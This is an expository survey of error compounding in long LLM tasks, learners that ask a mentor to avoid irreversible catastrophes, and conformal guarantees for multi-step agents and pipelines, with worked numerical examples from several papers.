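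### Do only a few decisions matter?

In the running total, every step must be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most text is different. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many of them follow almost automatically from the text before them. Only "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context. If k of n tokens are key, the proposed model is

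P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the rate for the rest, which is supposed to approach zero as context accumulates.

If each token in a 10,000-token text had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the text would be error-free about 0.005% of the time. If only 50 key tokens could be wrong, each with a 1% chance, it would be error-free 60.5% of the time. How the success rate declines with the text's length, n, then depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the success rate falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, the success rate levels off.

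The evidence that k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly with text length n is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stayed the same for longer texts, k would be proportional to n, and the chance of an error-free text would still decline exponentially. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 key tokens and be free of errors only about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other work and note that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

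### 196 dependent tool calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 digest, a 128-bit fingerprint of a text. The model had to call simple tools 196 times and carry four numbers from each call to the next, and every step mattered. If each call were 99% accurate and errors were independent, the model would succeed 14% of the time.

On one hosting provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs ended without a digest. If we count those as abstentions, the answer rate was 32%, the selective risk was 38%, and 20% of all 105 runs succeeded. The 20% figure is a rough estimate because Pai and Xian's log includes development runs that they aborted. A 62% success rate corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call, and a 20% rate corresponds to about 99.2%.

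Success depended heavily on whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it each turn. Without that reasoning, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls, even if the same text appeared in its visible messages. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models worked well without their earlier reasoning, so the benefit seems to depend on the model and the task.

The errors also followed patterns rather than occurring independently at random. Seven long runs skipped exactly the same rounds, 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64, and none of the successful runs did. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. From then on, the tools worked correctly but on wrong inputs, so every later result was wrong.

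### Voting on every step

A system can also correct errors before they reach the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, asks a language model for each move separately and gives it only the information needed for that move. It samples answers until one leads every other by m votes, then continues with that answer.

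Suppose each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

To see why, we can take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and swap right and wrong throughout, so that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has exactly m more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^m times as likely. This factor is the same for every sequence, so it also gives the odds of the wrong answer winning rather than the right one.

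At p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right. A lead of four raises it to 98.9%. At p = 90%, a lead of eight gives 97.6%, with an average of about ten votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting on single steps remains practical in very long tasks.

Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, and that relatively small models without extended reasoning were sufficient. They took the division into single moves as given, but most real tasks are harder to divide this way. Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting brought only small gains in their adding task. In one of their tests, the model could almost never add two numbers per turn without reasoning, so voting couldn't help, because it can't correct a step on which most samples are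 wrong.

Voting therefore requires the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one in every step, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one in even one step out of a million, the run will probably fail. When p = 40% and there is only one alternative, the right answer wins 16% of the time if a lead of four votes is required, and only 4% if a lead of eight is required. MAKER tries to reduce these errors by discarding malformed answers, since a formatting mistake can be a sign of faulty reasoning, but it can't detect a well-formed answer that is wrong in most samples.

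## What can be guaranteed when one mistake is irreversible?

Low regret is reassuring only if the learner can continue after each mistake. In the example with 100 experts, the expected loss of Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner exceeds the best expert's by at most about 23 over a million rounds. If that extra loss consisted of 23 surgical errors, each with a 10% chance of killing a patient, the probability of at least one death would be 91%.

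Most online learning theory aims for sublinear regret, meaning total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so average regret tends to zero. When some mistakes are irreversible, the total risk over all T rounds has to be small, and the learner can't find out which actions are fatal by trying them.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor instead of deciding alone, as an AI surgeon might ask a supervising doctor. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a crashed car or a serious medical error.

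### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy that need not be optimal. If the learner asks, the mentor reveals the right action under that policy and the learner takes it. The payoff of a round is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule, the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe. Regret is the difference between two such products:

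regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the learner's payoffs

Both products use the same sequence of inputs. The goal is for this regret to tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds.

Suppose the mentor is never at risk, and the learner takes a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds out of a million. The learner's average risk per round is only one in a million, but its probability of surviving all the rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Its regret is therefore about 0.63.

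The learner never sees the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner can therefore learn what is safe only from the mentor's answers.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, if a learner asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means the learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

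The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action is safe at the edges and riskiest in the middle, where the risk reaches L/(2f). The constant L limits how quickly risk can change as the input changes. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses for different sections can be independent, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others.

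Suppose L is 1, and the learner asks 10,000 times in a million rounds with 20,000 sections. It never asks in at least half of the sections, so it can only guess there. If half of the inputs fall in those sections, the learner takes the wrong action about 250,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 80,000 each time. Its chance of surviving is about 4%. By the same calculation, a learner that asks 100,000 times with 200,000 sections still has only a 73% chance of surviving.

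The number of sections must be well above the number of queries, so that most sections remain unexplored, but well below the number of rounds, or mistakes would carry too little risk. With a million sections, for example, even a learner that was wrong in every round would survive with at least 61% probability. If queries are a vanishing share of rounds, some number of sections always meets both conditions. The result holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

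As T grows, this construction needs mentor policies with more and more sections, so the family of possible policies has infinite VC dimension. A learner can do better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler family.

### What one answer reveals about nearby inputs

A simple family is still not enough if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, because the learner then has to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that, for some families of finite VC dimension, the learner can't guarantee this if it queries the mentor on only a vanishing share of steps. Li and colleagues' learner had the same difficulty when it had to abstain on 999 of 1,000 inputs to rule out one mistake.

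Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action for an input x′ is taken at another input x, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. So if the mentor's action for x is completely safe, an action that would certainly be fatal at x can't be the mentor's choice for any input closer to x than 1/L.

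Whether this assumption is realistic depends on how the inputs are encoded. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records size as a single number. A suitable encoding would need to place the two spots far apart.

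The learner does not need to know L or the encoding, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. In practice, it must reliably recognize unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem in machine learning.

### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses Hedge to propose an action in each round, treating the candidate policies as experts. It asks the mentor with a fixed probability p and uses the answer to update the policies' weights.

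The algorithm also checks whether the proposed action is familiar. It keeps a list of inputs on which it has asked for help because they were unfamiliar, together with the mentor's answers. If the mentor chose the proposed action for a listed input within distance r of the current one, the algorithm takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and adds the input and the answer to the list.

The random queries keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 2 ln N / p², however many rounds there are, if one of the N candidate policies is the mentor's. This bound comes from a 2024 analysis of Hedge by Russo and colleagues. The learner makes no mistake in rounds when it asks, because it copies the mentor, and this offsets the part of Hedge's regret that would otherwise grow with √T.

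The familiarity check limits how much risk each mistake can add. The learner acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action for an input within distance r, so by local generalization the action is at most Lr riskier than the mentor's choice for the current input.

To combine the two limits, Plaut and colleagues show that the difference between the two products is at most the sum of the extra risks in each round. Regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times Lr.

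Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1, and L is 1. Over a million rounds with p = 10% and r = 0.0001, the learner makes at most about 1,382 mistakes on average. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe, so that probability is at most about 14 percentage points higher than the mentor's. The learner asks roughly 100,000 questions at random. With two possible actions, unfamiliar inputs lead to at most about 21,000 more questions.

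The family of policies can also be infinite. If its Littlestone dimension is finite, an adversary may choose the inputs freely. If only its VC dimension is finite, the adversary may choose a distribution for each input, but the distribution can't put too much probability on any small region. In both cases, the learner approximates the family with a finite list of policies, and the list's length enters the bound only through its logarithm. However, the list can be too long to enumerate. For a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million rounds, it can contain about 2 × 10^54 policies.

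For thresholds on a line, where the Littlestone dimension is infinite, Plaut and colleagues give a much simpler algorithm that works for any inputs. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and repeats that answer for later inputs there. After an interval has been in use for many rounds, the algorithm splits it in two and asks again only in a half where it has not yet asked. With L = 1 and an initial interval length of 1/20,000, the algorithm asks at most 100,000 times in a million rounds and has regret of at most 0.01, with all constants included.

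An adversary can still force many mistakes by choosing inputs close to the cut-off. But under local generalization, both actions are almost equally safe there, so these mistakes add little risk.

### A million rounds in one dimension and in ten

For general families, Plaut and colleagues choose p and r so that regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) while the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the dimension of the inputs. The table shows these rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The distances apply to inputs whose coordinates lie roughly between 0 and 1.

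| Input dimension n | Distance r | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 966,000 |

In ten dimensions, the learner can't collect an answer close to every possible input, because dividing each coordinate into just ten parts gives 10 billion cells, far more than the number of rounds. It has to rely on answers for inputs up to 0.27 away, so a mistake can do correspondingly more harm. It must therefore make very few mistakes, so it asks at random in 72% of rounds.

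A regret of 0.52 would mean that the learner's chance of survival could be 52 percentage points below the mentor's, even though the learner asks in most rounds. Constants weaken the guarantee further. With 1,000 candidate policies and L = 1, the regret bound rises from 0.14 for one dimension to about 7 for ten, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

More rounds lower the regret rate, but very slowly in high dimensions. Halving the rate takes 8 times as many rounds when the dimension n is 1, and about 2 million times as many when n is 10. Reaching a rate of 0.01 when n is 10 takes 10^42 rounds.

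Numerical encodings of images and text commonly have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the theorem gives them no useful protection at realistic horizons. Useful protection is more likely if the inputs that actually occur vary in only a few ways, because the learner then needs fewer answers from the mentor to have one close to each input. Plaut and colleagues (2025) also suggest giving the learner a set of recorded mentor decisions at the start, so it does not have to get all its examples by asking.

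### When actions change later states

The regret defined above compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, even if the learner's own actions produced those inputs. Suppose an automated car turns onto an icy road where the mentor would also crash half the time. The turn adds nothing to the learner's regret unless its payoff already reflects this danger.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) model irreversible mistakes with a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the learner to its starting state. In their simplest example, the learner starts with two possible actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Without help, the learner cannot tell which action leads to which.

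Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, when each runs separately for T steps from the same starting state. A learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven loses reward in every later step. Under definitions that compare the two only in the states the learner reaches, the same learner would count as perfect from then on, since no action in Hell is better than any other.

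The proof splits this regret into two parts using the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states. One part measures how much worse the learner's states are than the mentor's, and the other measures how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the learner's states.

Plaut and colleagues bound the first part using the fact that the learner never sees payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the bound on total extra risk holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that describe the probabilities of moving to particular sets of states, provided local generalization applies to those probabilities too. If the total extra risk is at most R for all such payoffs, the learner's probability of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most about R at every step.

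With rewards between 0 and 1, worse states then reduce the expected reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, the learner's actions reduce it by at most another R, for a total loss of at most (T + 1)R. The factor of T appears for the same reason as in imitation learning, where one early mistake can make every later step worse.

Here R shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so total regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). These exponents differ from those in the table because the 2025 paper uses a different basic learner and different settings. For a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret and the number of queries are each about 32,000 for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10.

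The bound on regret in total reward is sublinear and does not vanish, but it still limits the probability of an early catastrophe. Suppose the mentor earns a reward of 1 in each of a million steps, and the learner's regret is at most 32,000. A mistake in the first half that ends all reward loses at least 500,000 in reward, so its probability can be at most 6.4%. The same bound would allow a fatal mistake in the last 1,000 steps with any probability, so the separate bound on total risk is needed to limit late mistakes.

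Plaut and colleagues cite two earlier methods, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019), that also used outside help to bound regret when actions are irreversible. Both require a finite number of states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. The new result allows infinitely many states, but the dimension n replaces the number of states as the main obstacle.

### Preparing for the worst plausible world

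A learner can also reason about how the world might work instead of relying on similar inputs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that starts with a finite or infinite list of world-models and a prior probability for each. A world-model predicts observations and rewards from the entire history, so the agent does not need to see any state twice.

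At each step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. This makes it avoid actions that even one of these models predicts will end badly.

An agent this cautious would explore too little, so it can hand a decision to a mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its current beliefs, and uses them to compute the reward the mentor would earn. The mentor decides if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

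The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, provided that checking whether it has occurred is computationally simple enough. With high probability, the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor might. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even recognize it when it occurs.

The proof uses a hypothetical world-model identical to the true one, except that reward is zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so whatever the agent observes, the hypothetical model's weight stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. The true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value w, so if β is close enough to 1, the hypothetical model is among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses another action or lets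 the mentor decide.

The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/(cw). Suppose the true model starts with 1% of the agent's belief (w = 0.01) and the imagined model starts with a thousandth of that (c = 0.001). To limit the probability to 5%, the agent has to consider models that cover 99.99995% of its belief (β = 0.9999995). If the mentor acts alone until the true model's weight has risen to 50%, covering 99.9975% is enough. But designers who can't describe the event can't calculate c, so they would not know whether their chosen β is high enough.

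Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help with a probability that tends to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These performance results give no rates, so we can't tell from them how many questions the agent will ask in its first million steps.

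The true world-model must also be on the agent's list, and the calculations are intractable unless the list is very simple. Plaut and colleagues' method avoids both requirements and provides rates, but it needs local generalization and a known family of policies that includes the mentor's.

### Is it safe to stop and ask?

Both approaches assume that help arrives instantly. When Plaut and colleagues' learner asks for help, it receives the mentor's action for the current input and the mentor's payoff for that round. The world does not change between the question and the answer, and asking adds no risk. The extension to Markov decision processes keeps this assumption, and Cohen and Hutter's mentor also chooses the action in the same step that the agent asks.

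Treating abstention as safe is reasonable for a system that reads X-rays and can leave a difficult one for a doctor. It is much less reasonable for a car in fast traffic, where the situation may change before a human can respond. Abstention can also be unsafe for a software agent that stops between two steps that belong together, such as deleting an old database and restoring its contents elsewhere. Users may be left without their data if the agent stops to ask just after the deletion rather than before it, when everything is still intact.

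Such pauses are almost inevitable over long tasks. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of asking at each step, it pauses ten times on average in a 100-step task, and only about one task in 38,000 has no pauses. If each pause has a 1% chance of spoiling the task, pauses alone spoil almost 10% of tasks.

Even a tiny risk from each query can undo the guarantee. Suppose the delay from each query adds a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The 100,000 queries in the one-dimensional example then add a risk of about 9.5%, far more than the regret rate of 1%. The 720,000 queries in ten dimensions add about 51%. Since the number of queries grows with T, any fixed risk per query eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain. For the regret to keep vanishing, the risk per query would have to fall faster than the number of queries grows.

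Designers could instead give the agent a fallback that is safe even without a mentor's answer, such as pulling over or restoring a backup. The agent must be able to reach the fallback from wherever it stops, and someone must know that the fallback is safe. Plaut and colleagues cite two methods that learn unknown safety constraints without a mentor. Both assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, is reset periodically and can observe the safety costs of its actions.

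The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million rounds. Even a learner that was certain to fail would then have a regret of at most 0.00005. For the mentor to have a 99% chance of surviving a million rounds, its average risk per round must be about 1 in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

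A human mentor may also become less careful after thousands of questions, whereas the theorems assume the mentor's policy is fixed. The learner reuses each recorded answer for similar inputs, so one careless answer can affect many later decisions. The share of rounds in which the learner asks also falls slowly. At the one-dimensional rate, it is 10% over a million rounds and 1% over a trillion.

A mentor who watches and intervenes, instead of waiting for questions, has to recognize when the agent's actions are leading to disaster. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never carry out a complicated sequence of disastrous actions might still fail to recognize one when an agent begins it. Their agent needs a mentor who wouldn't cause such a disaster, but the mentor doesn't have to foresee one.

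## How can one guarantee cover every step of a task?

A developer can use records of past runs to decide when an agent should ask for help. Split conformal prediction does this for a single prediction by setting a threshold on the model's confidence. A trajectory-level guarantee must limit the probability that anything goes wrong in the whole run.

### Dividing the error budget

The simplest way to keep the probability of any error in a k-step run to at most α is to limit each step's error probability to α/k. The union bound guarantees the overall limit no matter how the steps depend on one another. For 20 steps and α = 10%, each step's limit is 0.5%.

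Such a strict limit requires a lot of data. The cut-off for each step is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α/k), rounded up, among n calibration scores. With fewer than 199 examples, that rank exceeds n, so the prediction set must include every possible answer. A 10% limit on a single step needs only nine examples. With 1,000 examples, the cut-off under the stricter limit is the fifth-highest score.

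The sets also grow as the error limit gets stricter. Suppose the right answer is the model's first choice 90% of the time, among its first two choices 99% of the time and among its first three 99.9% of the time. If all sets have the same size, a 10% limit requires one option per step, but a 0.5% limit requires three. An agent that asks for help whenever a set has more than one option would then ask at every step.

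A good confidence score lets the agent ask a human less often, but only up to a point. If the model is wrong at 10% of steps and the human is always right, the agent must ask at 9.5% of steps or more to reduce the per-step error rate to 0.5%. Even at that minimum, if the questions occur independently across steps, about 86% of 20-step runs contain at least one.

Many of these questions may be unnecessary. If all the errors fell in the same tenth of runs, the agent could meet the 10% limit for whole runs without ever asking. Dividing the budget can't make use of this overlap because it limits each step's error rate separately.

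### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

Better confidence estimates for single steps don't solve the problem. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the steps where it reports 90% confidence. In Lin and colleagues' coin example, an agent that reports 50% confidence at both steps is calibrated at each, whether the task succeeds half the time or never.

Lin and colleagues also measured calibration in real agent runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. They compared confidence with success at several checkpoints during a run instead of only at the end. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

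Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence, and is right 95% of the time at early checkpoints and 70% at late ones. If four fifths of the checkpoints are early, its average success rate is 90%, although it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at the late ones.

### The worst step of a run

A developer can instead treat a whole run as one calibration example. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions.

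At each step, the model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence in that option. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human, who picks the right option or stops the robot if that option is missing.

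To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues collect runs in which every action is correct and record the model's confidence in the correct option at each step. A run's score is the lowest of these values. With 99 calibration runs and a 10% error limit, the threshold is the 90th-highest score.

The lowest confidence in the correct option during a run reaches the threshold exactly when the confidence at every step does. So if a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the correct option passes the threshold at every step with probability at least 90%. The threshold is the same at every step, so the robot can apply it without knowing what comes later.

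The calibration runs contain only correct actions, so a robot that makes a mistake may face situations that none of them include. But as long as the correct option passes the threshold, the robot takes it, either alone or with the human's help, and the run continues as a calibration run would. The robot can go off this path only at a step where the correct option fails the threshold, and the probability that a run contains any such step is at most 10%. Foster and colleagues used similar reasoning for their result on imitation.

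The advantage over dividing the budget depends on how often errors occur in the same runs. If 20 steps are equally hard and independent, the threshold allows the correct option to be missing at 0.53% of steps, hardly more than the 0.5% allowed by dividing the budget. If low confidence always affects all the steps of the same runs, the threshold allows 10%. In both cases, the minimum number of calibration runs falls from 199 to nine.

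### A robot that sorts toy food

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences. The model's instructions revealed only some of these preferences. The target was a 75% success rate. The comparison method, Simple Set, added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passed a set level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods planned equally well, then ran each method 50 times on the real robot.

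| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 runs, very close to its target, but that result is compatible with true success rates between about 60% and 85%.

The guarantee does not require a good model, but a worse one triggers more requests for help. In a kitchen task with a single planning step and a target of 85%, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E. It still produced correct plans 87% of the time, but it triggered requests for help in 86% of trials. Google's PaLM-2L, which planned equally well, triggered them in 67%.

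The guarantee covers the plan, not its execution. With PaLM-2L, 87% of the kitchen robot's plans were correct, but it completed 76% of its tasks. The theorem assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever the model chooses. A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), also considers whether an action is feasible, to align confidence more closely with task success.

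The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Labelling 400 calibration tasks took about four hours for tasks with several steps. To be 99% sure that this particular calibration set gives a success rate of at least 75%, the developer has to aim for about 80%.

The human must also answer faithfully. If several options are acceptable, the human must choose the one the model is most confident in, because the calibration uses the sequence of actions those choices produce. KnowNo therefore lists the options in order of confidence.

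### The same score in a language pipeline

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies this approach to text that passes through several models. In the main experiment, one model finds names in news sentences, a second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and a third assigns it a type, such as person or organization. Each stage has a score that rises as confidence falls, and a sentence's score is the highest of the three. Taking the highest score is equivalent to taking the lowest confidence, as KnowNo does, although Kotte describes KnowNo as lacking a guarantee for all stages together.

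Kotte used 1,000 calibration sentences, 500 test sentences and a target of 90%. All three stages passed the threshold on 96.4% of the test sentences. Dividing the budget gave 93.4%, and calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave 86.5%. In a simulation with six stages, separate calibration gave about 53%, as expected if the stages were independent.

However, these figures don't show how often the pipeline was right. Kotte defines the scores as each model's confidence in the label it predicted, so a sentence with a confident wrong label counts as covered. This also applies to the 100% coverage that Kotte reports for Twitter and Wikipedia text with thresholds from news sentences.

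Coverage was also further from its targets than expected from the theorem. With 1,000 calibration sentences and no tied scores, average coverage should exceed the target by at most 0.1 percentage points. It was 96.4% for both the 90% and 95% targets, which suggests that many scores were tied. For the 80% target, it was 76.6%.

With a 90% target, the first stage alone covered 86.0% of Kotte's test sentences. When Kotte mixed the calibration and test sentences and split them again at random, average coverage was 90.2%. Coverage probably fell short because the test sentences were harder than the calibration sentences, in which case the two sets were not exchangeable.

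A single threshold also works best if the stages have comparable scores. If one stage usually has much higher scores than the others, it largely determines the threshold, and the other stages may return needlessly large sets.

### Auditing stages that are already calibrated

To score each run by its worst step, a developer needs the scores of all stages on the same runs. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) considers systems whose stages come from different vendors, where an auditor may know only whether each stage's prediction set contained the right answer.

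Li's example is an agent that monitors network traffic. Its first stage classifies traffic as normal or as one of four categories of attack, and its second identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage gets half of a 10% error budget. Li tested six open-weight models on two datasets, with 500 calibration examples for one and 150 for the other.

On average, both stages' sets contained the right label in 92.7% of cases. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset fell below the 90% target, at 89.4%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets.

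An audit can give an upper bound on the failure rate of the particular system a company deploys. The auditor counts the runs in which either stage failed and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 397 audited runs for one dataset and 109 for the other, the average bound was 12.4%, above the 10% budget. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, the average fell to 8.6%, although the bounds for five of the 12 combinations stayed at or above 10%.

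An auditor who has only summary figures can calculate how often at least one of two stages fails by adding their individual failure rates and subtracting the rate at which both fail. Combining separate confidence limits for these three rates gave an average limit of 9.9% on the same data. This is weaker than the limit from the direct count because the uncertainty in all three rates adds up.

With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can give a limit that is too low. Suppose three stages always fail together, with a probability of 3%. Their individual failure rates add up to 9%, and so do the three pairwise overlaps. Subtracting the overlaps therefore gives a limit of zero, when the true probability of a failure is 3%.

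Li uses an older result that avoids this by subtracting only the overlaps of pairs that connect all the stages without forming a loop. The auditor can, for instance, pair each stage with the one before it. A stage adds a new failed run only if the previous stage did not fail in that run, so it adds at most its own failure rate minus its overlap with the previous stage. In the example, this gives 9% − 6% = 3%, which is correct.

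If 20 steps each fail 0.5% of the time, and each pair of neighbouring steps fails together 0.4% of the time, the upper limit on the chance that any step fails would drop from 10% to 2.4%. But an auditor would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one joint failure of a given pair, and many more to measure the joint failure rate accurately.

Li's experiments include only two stages. In longer chains, knowing how often each pair of stages fails together is less informative about the chance that at least one stage fails. In one of Li's examples, three stages each fail half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The probability that at least one stage fails can be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three fail together.

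In the experiments, how often errors at the two stages overlapped depended on the dataset. The average correlation between failures was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. On the second dataset, failures coincided about as much when different models handled the two stages as when one model handled both, which suggests that some inputs were hard for all the models. An earlier version of the experiment, in which the second label was only a new name for the first, had found an average correlation of 0.78.

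Li also tested the effect of a change in traffic by calibrating the first stage on one dataset and running it on the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 prediction sets contained the right label, even though the model's first choice was right up to 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets in each test were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the right labels.

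### How much abstention is unavoidable?

The minimum abstention rate from Kotte's paper on conformal risk control, (μ − α)/(1 − α), also applies to whole runs. Here μ is the share of runs that fail when the system never abstains, and α is the permitted failure rate among completed runs. The table shows this minimum for α = 10% when each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

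| Steps per run | Runs with an error | Minimum share of runs with an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 59.3% |

In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, 13 of the 34 digests were wrong. To cut the error rate to 10%, the system would have had to withhold at least 31% of its digests, even if it could identify every wrong one.

Kotte extends the minimum to losses that allow partial credit. Let M be the largest possible loss of one output and p the share of outputs that the system gives. The outputs it gives contribute at most αp to the average loss μ, and those it withholds would have contributed at most M(1 − p). These add up to μ, so the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(M − α) of inputs. For μ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the minimum is 11% if M is 1 and 25% if M is 0.5, because each abstention can avoid less loss when M is smaller.

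A system can reach the minimum for runs that either succeed or fail only if its score ranks the failures below the successes and it has enough calibration data to prove that it meets the target. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on single outputs such as extracted names and short answers. With targets of 20% or stricter, the most successful of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them.

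If a human correctly completes the runs in which the system abstains, those runs count as successes, and the minimum abstention rate falls to μ − α, where μ is the failure rate without help and α is the allowed failure rate. KnowNo's planner was right in 41% of runs without help and 76% with it, so at least 35% of runs needed a question. The robot asked in 92% of runs because it could not use its confidence score to identify the runs that would fail without help.

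### When other agents change the scores

Ren and colleagues' proof assumes that a run resembles the calibration runs until the robot makes a mistake. This may not hold if the model also reads messages from other agents, because a wrong message can change its confidence in the correct answer before it has made any mistake of its own.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured this effect with four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. They calibrated prediction sets with each model answering alone, then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

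Set coverage fell to about 74%, against a target of 90%. The pressure removed the correct answer from the set on 19.8% of questions and added it on 3.2%. When the other agents disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

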